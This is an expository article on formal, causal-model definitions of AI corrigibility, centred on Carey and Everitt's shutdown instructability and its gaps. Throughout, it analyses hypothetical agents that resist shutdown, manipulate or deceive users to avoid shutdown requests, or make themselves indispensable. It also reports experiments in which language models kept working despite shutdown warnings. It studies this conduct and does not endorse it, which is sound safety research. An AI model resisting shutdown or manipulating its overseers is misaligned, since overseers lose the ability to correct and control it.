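# Formal definitions of corrigibility in causal models: what they guarantee and what they leave out

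## What corrigibility means and how causal models describe it

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, and does not manipulate them. *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), introduced the term to the technical literature. Designers who cannot write all of human value into a machine might still be able to build one that remains open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray, as Nayebi (2026) describes the goal. Whether this goal is really more modest depends on what exactly "corrigible" means, and several researchers have tried to define it mathematically. Some of the most explicit attempts use causal models, which are diagrams with functions attached that can represent what the agent does, what the human asks for, and whether the agent stops.

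### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. Soares and colleagues argue that, for almost any utility function, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score can score higher by running than by being off, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a job and nothing if it stops early, its operators will press the off button with probability one half, and it loses 1 point if it disables the button. It then averages 5 points if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it. This result doesn't depend on what the job is or require the agent to fear death. Learning that its programmers meant to give it a different utility function doesn't help either, because switching to that function scores badly under the one it has. The argument does need premises about the agent's goals.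 Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that self-preservation can serve one goal while damaging the whole set. *The Veto Variable* (2026) limits its own version of the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and human intervention as interference. An agent that took the intervention as evidence about what it should be doing might have reason to accept it.

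### Four informal criteria

Soares and colleagues did not offer a complete definition. They listed four things that a corrigible system must do at the very least:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
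4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any new agent that it builds must be corrigible too.

The first criterion on its own is trivial for a simple program to meet, since the program stops when someone presses the button. Problems arise with agents capable enough to consider other options. Such an agent could obey every press of the button but persuade its operators not to press it. It could also leave a broken wire in the button unrepaired, or hand its work to a subagent, another system that it creates or delegates to, and then switch itself off while the subagent carries on.

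To make the topic analysable, the same researchers narrowed it to a single shutdown button and listed five requirements for the agent's utility function. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. The agent should have reason to build subagents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands, and should otherwise carry out its ordinary task. This second list has no separate requirement for repairing safety measures.

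The ban on causing the press is meant to prevent deliberate harm. An agent with a strong enough preference for being off, and no way to reach the button itself, might do harm so that its operators press it. Thorstad drops this requirement from his own version of the problem. He does not assume it is undesirable for an agent to encourage its shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Both positions seem reasonable, which suggests that the informal idea of corrigibility leaves room for different definitions even with one button and one agent.

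### What a definition can certify

A formal definition guarantees behaviour when someone proves that, under stated assumptions, every agent that meets the definition also satisfies a stated conclusion. The guarantee covers only that conclusion. For example, a proof that an agent always shuts down after the operator presses a button does not show whether a flattered or misinformed operator will ever press it.

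Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a utility function that rewards safe shutdown. They concede in a footnote that this is unrealistic, because describing safe shutdown is itself a hard problem. Programmers who lack such a function cannot use a result that depends on it, even if the derivation is correct.

A proof can also establish less than its user wanted. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a hypothetical software tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct, machine-checkable proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. The proof is valid, but the task specification didn't capture what the mathematician wanted. Corrigibility is especially prone to this problem because the everyday idea ("it lets us correct it") covers more than any formula that stands in for it.

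### Behaviour, incentive and intention

The four criteria mix different kinds of claim about an agent. "Does not attempt to manipulate" concerns the agent's intention. The five requirements for the button concern its incentives, or what it stands to gain under its own objective. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which gives the fullest treatment of corrigibility in causal models, bases its main definition on behaviour, meaning what the agent does and the consequences.

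*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) contains an example in which judging a system by its behaviour, its incentives or its intentions can give different verdicts. An algorithm recommends posts to a user and aims for as many clicks as possible. Its designers do not want it to polarise the user in order to make the clicks more predictable. The algorithm fails on behaviour if its posts polarise the user. It fails on incentive if changing the user's opinions is a means by which it can get more clicks, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. It fails on intention if it chose the posts in order to change those opinions. An algorithm that polarises people as a by-product, without gaining from it, fails on behaviour but not on incentive. An algorithm that could gain a great deal from polarising people fails on incentive, but it might still pass on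 behaviour if mediocre training kept it from finding the posts that would polarise them.

Soares and colleagues use deception to show why an agent's incentives matter. If a programmer adds a penalty for deception to the utility function of an agent that still benefits from misleading people, the agent has a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the programmer's definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if the search finds nothing. The system would pass a purely behavioural test for as long as it found no loophole.

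The reasons for defining corrigibility by behaviour are mostly practical. As Carey and Everitt note, one can test a behavioural property without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that the agent maximises a utility function. The second advantage is considerable because, as Levine remarks, a system trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially when deployment differs from training. An analysis of the reward's incentives could then be accurate about an objective that the deployed system does not have. A definition based on intention also requires formalising intent first.

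The same division appears in experiments on language models. Thorstad recounts a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models in the group (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of cases. This clearly shows how the models behaved. When a Google DeepMind team then told three leading models how to shut themselves down, by continuing to request the next task, the resistance vanished, which suggests that unclear instructions had caused much of it. More recently, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark of programming tasks,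 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. The researchers also sorted the reasons the models gave, such as the priority of the task or doubts about who had sent the request. They warn that these labels do not establish the underlying motivation, and about half of the non-compliant responses on the first benchmark included no justification.

### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called a structural function, that computes its value from other variables. A variable's parents are its direct inputs, and the model's graph has an arrow from each parent to that variable. The arrows never form a loop. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, all randomness comes from separate background variables that are independent of one another, and their values determine the values of all the other variables.

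A causal influence diagram represents an agent by adding decision nodes and utility nodes to a causal graph. A decision node has no structural function because the agent chooses its value, and the arrows into it show what the agent can observe when it chooses. A utility node holds a number that scores the outcome. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose each decision from what it observes, and Carey and Everitt assume this rule is deterministic. The policy supplies the missing functions, so the diagram and its functions become an ordinary causal model in which one can compute any probability or expected utility. To compare two agents, one changes the policy, keeps the rest of the model fixed and computes again.

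Causal models add interventions to ordinary probability. The intervention do(X=x) replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. In Levine's example, someone who sees smoke should raise their estimate that there is a fire, but someone who makes smoke with a smoke machine learns nothing about fires. A modeller can also replace a function with another function, for example to ask what would happen if the human reacted to the agent by a different rule.

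The distinction between observing and intervening matters a great deal for shutdown. Let H be the human's request, with H=0 standing for "shut down". Observing H=0 selects the runs in which the human asked for shutdown, along with whatever led them to ask. The intervention do(H=0) imposes the request regardless of its usual causes, even when the agent has just talked the human out of making it. An agent that always prevents the request never disobeys in ordinary operation, because it never receives a request to disobey, so it passes a criterion that counts only observed requests. The intervention still lets us work out what the agent would do if the request arrived.

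### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as a causal influence diagram, complete with its functions, that has one agent, two decisions and a causal path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

Other variables may lie along this path or beside it. The five named ones have fixed roles:

- D₁ is the agent's first decision, which can affect what the human asks for.
- H is the human's request, and H=0 is a request to shut down.
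- D₂ is the agent's second decision, which it makes after the request.
- S records whether shutdown has happened. S=0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down.
- U is the human's utility, on a scale where 0 is neutral.

The last item, U, measures how things go for the human, but the definition doesn't require the agent to maximise U or even to know it. The definition takes the agent's policy as given, so the agent may be pursuing clicks, paperclips or nothing coherent. The earlier model of Soares and colleagues had no separate variable for the human's utility.

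That model also handled shutdown differently. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again, and some of its final actions count as shutting down. Carey and Everitt instead separate the agent's decision D₂ from the shutdown event S, because either can happen without the other. An agent may have used D₁ to create subagents that will not stop, so it can "decide" to shut down at D₂ while S stays at 1. And a human who unplugs a robot brings about S=0 whatever the robot decides. Because the variables are separate, an agent's decision to stop doesn't count as shutdown if its own earlier actions have made that decision ineffective.

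The human in this model can follow any rule. H is an ordinary variable, and its function may describe someone who is careless, confused or easily led, whereas the human in the earlier off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chooses at least approximately rationally. A guarantee of good outcomes therefore needs a condition on how well the human responds. Carey and Everitt's own definition, shutdown instructability, requires obedience, vigilance and caution, with vigilance as the condition on the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) paraphrases these as shutting down on request, keeping the human informed enough to make the request when it is beneficial, and ensuring that shutdown does no harm.

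A single yes-or-no request is a small part of what people mean by correction. Carey and Everitt reply that a system which has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections, and that a long interaction can be divided into many small shutdown problems, where D₂ is the current decision and D₁ is everything the agent did before it. This is plausible for corrections that begin with stopping the machine, as people do today to fix a bug. Changing a system's goals while it keeps running, which the first of the four criteria also covers, would need a model with more kinds of request.

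### The chatbot example

Carey and Everitt's running example is a future, highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Some people value the conversation, but others would be better off without it. The chatbot may be able to steer the conversation to influence whether the user asks it to stop, and it may be able to ignore the request, for instance by opening a new chat window.

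Carey and Everitt reduce this to six variables. The user's latent values, L, are 1 if the conversation is good for the user and 0 if it is bad, with equal probability. The chatbot's first decision, M, is 1 if it manipulates the user and 0 if it does not. The user's request is H = M xor L, where "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The chatbot's second decision, O, determines whether it shuts down, so S = O. The user's utility is U = S(2L−1), which is 0 if the chatbot stops (S = 0) and +1 or −1, depending on L, if it continues.

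| L (user's values) | M (manipulate) | H (request) | U if the chatbot continues | U if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (conversation is good) | 0 | 1 (continue) | +1 | 0 |
| 0 (conversation is bad) | 0 | 0 (shut down) | −1 | 0 |
| 1 (conversation is good) | 1 | 0 (shut down) | +1 | 0 |
| 0 (conversation is bad) | 1 | 1 (continue) | −1 | 0 |

Without manipulation, the user asks for shutdown exactly when the conversation is bad for them. With manipulation, they ask exactly when it is not. This is slightly strange, since one would expect an attention-seeking chatbot to push every user towards staying. The reversed request no longer expresses what the user needs, but it loses no information, because a chatbot given the value of M can still recover L (L = H xor M). The example is simpler than the general shutdown problem in one respect, since S = O means there are no subagents to worry about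 and no plug to pull.

With M fixed at 0, observing a shutdown request and setting one by intervention give different probabilities for L. A user who asks for shutdown must have L=0, so P(L=0 | H=0) = 1. The intervention do(H=0) removes the arrows from M and L into H, so the request is no longer evidence about the user, and P(L=0 | do(H=0)) = 1/2. The arrow from H to the chatbot's second decision remains, so the chatbot receives the same signal in both cases, but under the intervention half of the users would have been glad to keep talking.

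## Shutdown instructability: obedience, vigilance and caution

The chatbot can fail its user by talking them out of asking it to stop, or by carrying on after they ask. Carey and Everitt rule out the first failure with a condition called vigilance and the second with obedience. They add a third condition, caution, because an agent can meet the other two and still leave people worse off. A policy that meets all three is *shutdown instructable*. Carey and Everitt wanted a property that was strong enough to guarantee something and still resembled the informal idea of corrigibility, and they achieved the first aim more fully than the second.

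### The three conditions

In these conditions, I is the information on which the human bases the request, given by the parents of H in the graph. For the chatbot's user, these are the user's values L and the manipulation M. U₀ is the utility the human would get if an intervention set S to 0 and left everything before it unchanged. All expectations assume that the agent follows its actual policy.

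- Obedience: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: whenever E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], the human requests shutdown (H=0). The agent *ensures vigilance* if this holds with probability 1.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Obedience rules out an agent that ignores shutdown requests or has launched copies of itself that won't stop. Because the condition uses an intervention, an agent can't satisfy it merely by preventing requests. Obedience requires nothing of the agent when the human wants it to continue, so an agent that stops without being asked is still obedient.

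Vigilance addresses agents that would obey a shutdown request but prevent the human from making one when it matters. It requires the human to ask for shutdown when continuing is worse, but allows the human to ask at other times too. The graph records only what influences the request, and the definition treats all of it as information available to the human. This includes M, even though manipulated users may not know that anyone has manipulated them. The two expectations are the correct ones for the model, whatever the human believes. If the chatbot convinces a user that a harmful conversation is good for them, the user can therefore fail to be vigilant without noticing any mistake.

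Informal versions of this condition differ slightly from the formula. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, describe it as ensuring a shutdown command whenever continuing has negative expected utility, and Carey and Everitt introduce it in much the same way. This matches the formula when shutdown is worth exactly 0, as it is for the chatbot's user. If continuing is worth −3 and stopping −10, only the informal version requires a shutdown request, even though stopping would make things worse. If continuing is worth +1 and stopping +4, only the formula requires one.

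The case of −3 and −10 also shows why Carey and Everitt need caution. Suppose an agent has taken over an electricity network, and switching it off would now cause a blackout. The human's utility would be −10 if the agent were switched off and −3 if it carried on. Obedience holds because the agent would shut down if asked, and vigilance holds because the human has no reason to ask. The human still ends up at −3, because the agent has made itself indispensable. Caution excludes this agent, since E[U₀] is −10.

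Of the three conditions, only caution depends on where the zero of the utility scale lies. Carey and Everitt note that one can shift any utility function so that 0 is whatever level the human requires. If 0 is how well the human was doing before the agent arrived, caution means that shutting the agent down leaves them, on average, at least that well off. With a lower zero, more agents satisfy caution. Obedience doesn't involve utility, and vigilance only compares two utilities, so moving the zero affects neither.

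The conditions may also need separate engineering. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a method for modifying an agent's goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. The method covers obedience but leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal, which would then have to give the agent reasons to keep people informed and to make shutdown harmless.

### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if E[U] ≥ 0 and prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. They do this by comparing what happens with what would have happened under shutdown, for each piece of information the human might have.

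1. Let A be the set of all values of I that have positive probability and for which E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I]. These are the situations in which the human does worse, on average, than they would under shutdown.
2. In every situation in A, vigilance implies that the human requests shutdown.
3. Obedience then implies that shutdown follows. Obedience concerns requests set by intervention, but imposing a request that the human was going to make anyway changes nothing, so the condition covers real requests too. The outcome in A is therefore the shutdown outcome, and E[U | I] = E[U₀ | I].
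4. Outside A, E[U | I] ≥ E[U₀ | I], simply because of how step 1 defines A. This step uses none of the three conditions.
5. Averaging over all situations, inside and outside A, gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀].
6. Caution says that E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

Vigilance and obedience together imply that E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and caution implies that E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0. Without caution, the human still does no worse than under shutdown, but this does not protect the customers of the electricity network, for whom both options are bad.

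A is empty whenever the agent is obedient and ensures vigilance, so steps 1 and 3 are consistent. By step 1, the human does strictly worse than under shutdown in every situation in A. By step 3, they do exactly as well, so no situation can be in A. For example, suppose a chatbot doesn't manipulate its user and does what they ask. When the conversation is bad, the user asks it to stop and it stops. The outcome is then 0, the same as under shutdown, so the situation is not in A. If the user had failed to ask, the outcome would have been −1, the situation would have been in A, and vigilance would have failed.

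*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) restates the result as a guarantee that the system does not harm its overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. The guarantee applies to expected utility, so individual runs can still go badly. An agent that achieves nothing also meets the guarantee.

### The chatbot's policies

The chatbot chooses whether to manipulate the user (M) and how to respond to the request (O). If O depends only on the request, H, the chatbot can follow one of four rules: obey (O = H), invert the request (O = 1−H), ignore it and carry on (O = 1), or always shut down (O = 0). Combined with the two values of M, these rules give eight policies, two of which share the last row of the table.

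| Policy | M | O | Expected utility | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 0 | H | +1/2 | pass | pass | pass |
| Manipulate and obey | 1 | H | −1/2 | pass | fail | pass |
| Manipulate and invert | 1 | 1−H | +1/2 | fail | pass | pass |
| Respect and invert | 0 | 1−H | −1/2 | fail | pass | pass |
| Respect and ignore | 0 | 1 | 0 | fail | pass | pass |
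| Manipulate and ignore | 1 | 1 | 0 | fail | fail | pass |
| Always shut down | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | pass | pass | pass |

Caution holds in every row because stopping is always worth 0 to this user.

Under the respect-and-obey policy, users who benefit from the conversation ask to continue and get +1. The others ask to stop and get 0, so the average is 1/2. Under the manipulate-and-obey policy, users who would benefit ask to stop and get 0, while those whom the conversation harms ask to continue and get −1. Vigilance fails for the harmed users because they don't ask to stop, even though stopping would be better for them.

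"Manipulate and obey" fails only vigilance, and "respect and invert" fails only obedience. Both give the human an expected utility of −1/2. The electricity network fails only caution, and the human's expected utility is also negative. The guarantee therefore no longer holds if any one of the three conditions is dropped.

A policy can also do well without meeting all three conditions. The manipulate and invert policy reverses the request twice, so the chatbot stops exactly when the conversation is bad. It scores 1/2, as much as respect and obey. Carey and Everitt call such a policy shutdown aligned, because it stops when it should, whatever the user says. It works here only because the chatbot knows exactly how its manipulation distorts the request. The respect and ignore policy also counts as beneficial, with a score of exactly 0, although half its users ask it to stop and it carries on.

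### Vigilance without a vigilant human

A chatbot that always shuts down meets all three conditions but is useless. Gunter and colleagues similarly describe agents that head straight for shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful. Allowing useless systems isn't a serious flaw in a safety condition, since designers can require usefulness separately.

More surprisingly, the useless chatbot still passes if it manipulates its user. With M=1, the user's requests are the wrong way round, so a user whom the conversation would harm asks the chatbot to continue. Vigilance holds vacuously, although this looks like the kind of lapse it should catch. The condition compares shutdown with what the agent will actually do, and this agent will shut down anyway. The two sides are therefore equal, and the condition doesn't require the user to request shutdown.

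The same thing can happen with a useful agent. Suppose that the chatbot can observe the user's values directly, that it stops whenever the conversation is bad or the user asks, and that this user never asks. The chatbot is obedient, because it would stop if asked. It is cautious as before. It also ensures vigilance, because continuing never turns out worse than stopping. The user gets an average of 1/2 without having supervised anything. So an agent can ensure vigilance without keeping its human alert and well informed, by leaving nothing that the human needs to stop.

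One possible repair is to compare shutdown with what would happen if the agent always continued, whatever it actually plans to do. The manipulative chatbot that always shuts down would then fail, as intuition suggests it should, but the benefit proof would no longer hold. Suppose a user can't tell good conversations from bad, and continuing is worth +2 in half of cases and −1 in the other half. A chatbot that can tell the difference continues only in the bad ones, and it stops if asked. If it always continued, the user would average +1/2, so the revised condition wouldn't require a shutdown request. Under the chatbot's actual policy, the user averages −1/2, so Carey and Everitt's condition does require one. Judging vigilance against the actual policy lets some odd cases through, but it also protects people from agents that continue in the worst cases.

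Vigilance is demanding for the human, who must respond correctly to a policy they may know little about. Carey and Everitt point out that a human with very little information can still be vigilant by requesting shutdown every time. If they know more about what the agent will do, they can remain vigilant with fewer requests. This seems to be the best argument for having the agent explain its plans, although the definition does not require it to.

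### Caution is only an average

Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without disutility. Gunter and colleagues similarly say that shutting it down is never harmful. The formula is weaker than either description, because it averages over circumstances. Suppose that shutting an agent down is worth +2 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Then

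E[U₀] = 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +0.8,

and the agent passes, even though one shutdown in ten would be a disaster.

In that tenth of cases, the agent can be just as indispensable as the one running the electricity network. Suppose continuing is then worth −9 and the human can tell when this is the case. A vigilant human does not ask for shutdown, since −9 is better than −10, and so they lose 9. In the remaining cases, vigilance and obedience ensure that they get at least +2 on average. Their overall expected utility is therefore at least 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 9 = +0.9. The benefit theorem still holds, but it does not guarantee that the human can shut the agent down in any particular case without ending up worse off than if it had continued.

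Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any aversion to risk, which partly answers the objection. Someone who dreads the rare disaster should assign it a lower utility, and once that utility falls below −18, the average drops below zero and the agent fails. This handles the problem in principle, but the verdict then depends on getting an extreme and rarely observed value right.

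A stricter definition could require shutdown to be harmless in every circumstance, as the informal descriptions suggest. That would exclude agents that make themselves indispensable only occasionally. It would also exclude any agent doing work that is sometimes dangerous to interrupt, such as surgery, unless it could hand over safely at every moment. Requiring shutdown to be harmless only on average allows such work, provided interrupting it is harmless enough the rest of the time.

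### Weak shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, in which vigilance and caution stay the same but the agent only has to obey requests that actually occur:

P(S≠0, H=0) = 0.

Under this condition, there is zero probability that the human asks for shutdown and the agent doesn't shut down. A fully obedient agent always meets the condition, but an agent can meet it without being fully obedient.

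Suppose every user benefits from the conversation, so L is always 1. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate users never receives a shutdown request, so it could be built to ignore such requests entirely and still be weakly shutdown instructable. Vigilance holds because continuing is always better, caution holds because stopping is worth 0, and the chatbot never disobeys an actual request. It isn't fully shutdown instructable, because an intervention that sets H=0 wouldn't stop it.

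The weak version gives the same guarantee of benefit, because step 3 of the proof needs obedience only where a vigilant human actually asks for shutdown. The stronger condition matters when the model is wrong or the human changes. If someone who dislikes the conversation starts using this chatbot, they will ask it to stop, it will ignore them, and they will get −1. Carey and Everitt defend the strict requirement on these grounds, arguing that if an agent would disobey in situations that never arise in the model, there are possible worlds in which the human suffers because they can't control it.

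The weak version also relies more on vigilance, because no other condition can rule out an agent that avoids disobeying by preventing necessary shutdown requests.

The two versions require different tests. Watching an agent in ordinary use can reveal whether it obeys the requests that people happen to make, but learning about full obedience requires a tester to issue requests that would not otherwise have occurred. The *ShutdownMod* experiments did roughly this by inserting shutdown requests into recorded work sessions, though only for the sessions in their sample.

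### Comparison with the four informal criteria

Carey and Everitt argue that obedience covers most of the four criteria that Soares and colleagues listed. Obedience requires shutdown to follow the request, so the agent has to assist with it, keep the shutdown mechanism working and make sure that its subagents stop.

Obedience matches the informal criterion well for shutdown itself. If a wire in the off switch breaks and the agent leaves it broken, a shutdown request may fail to produce S=0, so the agent is not obedient. Obedience is stricter here than the informal criterion, which lets the agent merely notify its programmers. An agent that reports the broken wire but would keep running if someone pressed the button fails the formal condition. But obedience doesn't require the agent to repair anything that plays no part in shutdown. A broken activity log matters only if people need it to know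 when to request shutdown, and then it affects vigilance.

How a modeller draws the graph also affects which condition a fault violates. If H is the human's press of the button, a broken wire acts after H, so obedience fails. If H is the signal that arrives at the machine, the same fault can prevent H=0, so vigilance may fail instead. The formal result is the same, but an engineer looking for the fault would get different advice.

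Soares and colleagues want an agent to create new agents only if these are corrigible themselves. The formal definition requires less of subagents. Under obedience, they must stop when the human asks the original agent to shut down, but they don't have to accept changes to their goals or answer questions truthfully unless this affects the request or the shutdown.

The remaining criterion, on manipulation, has no direct counterpart among the three conditions. An agent may influence H as much as it likes so long as the human still asks for shutdown when continuing is worse. A rule against every kind of influence on the request would be too broad because, as Soares and colleagues observe, an action can make a shutdown less likely without being manipulative. For example, an agent might take extra care to make a new subagent corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that the agent is corrigible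 too. A rule against manipulation alone would need a definition of manipulation, which an agent with reasons to mislead people would try to get around. Carey and Everitt avoid both problems by judging the outcome, but their conditions therefore permit any manipulation with an acceptable outcome.

### Manipulation that the definition permits

Carey and Everitt acknowledge much of this. A shutdown instructable agent may influence people's moods, their preferences, and the instructions they give on matters other than shutdown. If this does harm, the agent must do enough good to make up for it, since otherwise a vigilant human would request shutdown. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

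Suppose the cure is worth +10 and the manipulation −4, while shutting down at the outset is worth 0. Continuing is worth +6, so a vigilant human lets the agent run. They would prefer the cure without the manipulation, but they can't ask for this with a single yes-or-no request. If the agent delivered the cure first instead of together with the manipulation, shutdown at that point would be worth +10 and continuing +6, so vigilance would require a shutdown request before the manipulation began. Dividing a long interaction into many small shutdown problems, as Carey and Everitt suggest, would therefore rule out some of this behaviour, but it wouldn't help when the agent can spread the manipulation through the useful work.

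The three conditions allow manipulation that doesn't lower the human's utility, even if it brings no benefit. In the chatbot example, utility depends only on the user's values and on whether the conversation continues. Manipulation alone therefore doesn't lower it, and a chatbot can manipulate the user and then shut down without violating any condition. Anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself has to include it in the utility function, because the conditions don't penalize it separately.

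An agent may also manipulate a person into being vigilant. It could frighten a complacent operator into requesting shutdown whenever shutdown would be better, as long as other benefits outweigh the harm done by the fear. Thorstad, who drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, might accept some versions of this, but Soares and colleagues, who impose the ban, would not. Caution partly protects against the case that worries them, in which an agent does damage to get itself switched off. If the agent does 5 points of damage to provoke the request and nothing else of value happens, shutdown leaves the human at −5, and the agent isn't cautious. It could still count as cautious if it had done 5 points of good beforehand.

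Carey and Everitt are more confident about the forms of manipulation that matter most for shutdown, claiming that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. This seems too strong. In the earlier example, the user can't tell good conversations from bad, and continuing is worth +2 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the chatbot knows which it is but says nothing, and continues in either case unless the user asks it to stop. Given what the user knows, continuing is worth +1/2 on average and stopping is worth 0, so a vigilant user doesn't have to ask. The chatbot is also obedient and cautious. If it had told the truth, the user would have stopped the bad conversations and averaged +1. The chatbot is therefore still shutdown instructable, even though it avoided those shutdowns by withholding information.

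The chatbot could also tell every user that the conversation is good for them. Because every user gets the same message, it carries no information, so the correct expectation is still +1/2 and the lie is also allowed. A threat that the agent would carry out lowers the value of shutdown, so caution excludes it if that value falls below zero on average. An empty threat leaves the value of shutdown unchanged, so only vigilance can exclude it, by requiring a shutdown request whenever continuing is worse.

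The definitions imply that a shutdown instructable agent can't use threats, lies or silence to keep running when, given everything that influences the human's request, continuing is worse on average than shutting down. This excludes the most dangerous cases, but it doesn't require the agent to share information that would have changed the human's mind.

### A property of an agent and a human together

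Vigilance depends on how the human responds, so the same policy can be shutdown instructable with one person but not with another. Carey and Everitt state that the property holds relative to a particular human and interaction.

For the chatbot that respects and obeys its user, both the expected utility and whether the three conditions hold depend on the user. If the user asks it to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for them, all three conditions hold and the expected utility is 1/2. If the user always asks it to stop, the conditions still hold, but the expected utility is 0. If the user never asks it to stop, they get +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the expected utility is again 0, but vigilance fails whenever the conversation is bad. If the user asks it to stop exactly when the conversation is good, the expected utility is −1/2 and vigilance fails.

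The contrary user behaves like a manipulated one, since H = 1−L in both cases. This chatbot did nothing to cause the problem, but it fails just as the manipulative chatbot does. Calling it incorrigible would be strange, and Carey's later summary is perhaps fairer here because it lists vigilance as a condition on the overseer. The original definition asks the agent to *ensure* vigilance, so an agent paired with a careless person has to act, perhaps by informing them better, prompting them at the right moment, or stopping of its own accord.

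A designer who wants to use the definition must therefore specify the user as well as the machine. Tests with attentive engineers are weak evidence about the same system when tired or distracted customers use it. A customer who is vigilant at first may also come to trust the system and stop checking what it does.

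## Shutting down when needed versus shutting down when told

Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it stops whenever the human needs it to. A shutdown instructable agent instead relies on a vigilant human to ask it to stop. This requires constant supervision, which can be impractical. Jan Leike and colleagues named this problem "absent supervision" in 2017. Proposals for "fiduciary AI", which would act for a person much as a trustee does, are meant to avoid it.

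### Shutdown alignment

The definition starts from the same comparison as vigilance. A policy is shutdown aligned if, for every value of I (the human's information) with positive probability,

E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I] implies P(S=0 | I) = 1.

Vigilance requires the human to ask for shutdown in these situations. Alignment requires shutdown to happen whether or not the human asks for it, so the request H does not appear in its condition.

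The manipulate-and-invert chatbot meets the condition while disobeying every request. It continues with users who ask it to stop, all of whom benefit, and stops for those who ask it to continue. Carey and Everitt expect a real system of this kind to rely on preferences it infers from past interactions or other data.

An aligned agent may stop more often than necessary, so one that always stops qualifies. The only time it has to stop is when continuing is worse given what the human knows. The earlier user, for example, can't tell good conversations (+2) from bad ones (−1). A chatbot that always continues with this user counts as aligned, even if it prolongs the half of its conversations that it can tell are harmful.

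The definition of shutdown alignment is equivalent to requiring that the human, whatever information they have, never does worse on average than under shutdown. This is because the two expectations are equal when shutdown is certain, as in the benefit proof. A shutdown-aligned policy also ensures vigilance, because the human never has a reason to ask for shutdown. An agent is therefore shutdown instructable exactly when it is shutdown aligned, cautious and obedient. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot meets all of these conditions except obedience.

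### How alignment and instructability are related

Carey and Everitt prove that every cautious, shutdown aligned policy is beneficial. The proof is almost the same as the one for shutdown instructability, which used vigilance and obedience only to show that shutdown happens whenever continuing is worse, and shutdown alignment guarantees this directly. Caution is still necessary, because the agent running the electricity network is shutdown aligned but not beneficial.

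Every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, because vigilance and obedience together guarantee shutdown whenever continuing is worse.

The converse is false, as the manipulate-and-invert chatbot shows, but Carey and Everitt offer a partial one. An aligned policy is *weakly* shutdown instructable, which includes obeying the shutdown requests that actually occur, if it meets four conditions:

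- It does not shut down indiscriminately: P(S=0) ≠ 1.
- Its second decision determines shutdown: P(D₂=S) = 1.
- It remains uncertain about the human's values.
- It is cautious.

The ban on indiscriminate shutdown excludes a chatbot that always shuts down. Such a chatbot is aligned whatever its users ask for, so its alignment doesn't show that it responds to them. It would still count as weakly instructable, so the ban matters more for the proof than for the conclusion.

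Requiring D₂ to determine shutdown excludes agents that stop for some other reason. Without this requirement, a robot that never responds to requests could still count as aligned because a bystander unplugs it whenever it becomes harmful. The requirement also excludes an agent that decides to stop while its subagents carry on.

The uncertainty condition excludes the manipulate-and-invert chatbot, which can safely ignore a request to stop because it can decode the request as a sign that the conversation is good for the user. An agent that meets the condition can never rule out, after a request to stop, that continuing would be worse. If it must stop whenever continuing would be worse, it has to obey every such request.

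Caution is on the list because weak instructability includes it and alignment does not. The conclusion covers only the weak form because alignment concerns only situations that arise in the model, so an aligned agent could still ignore a request that no vigilant human would make in the model.

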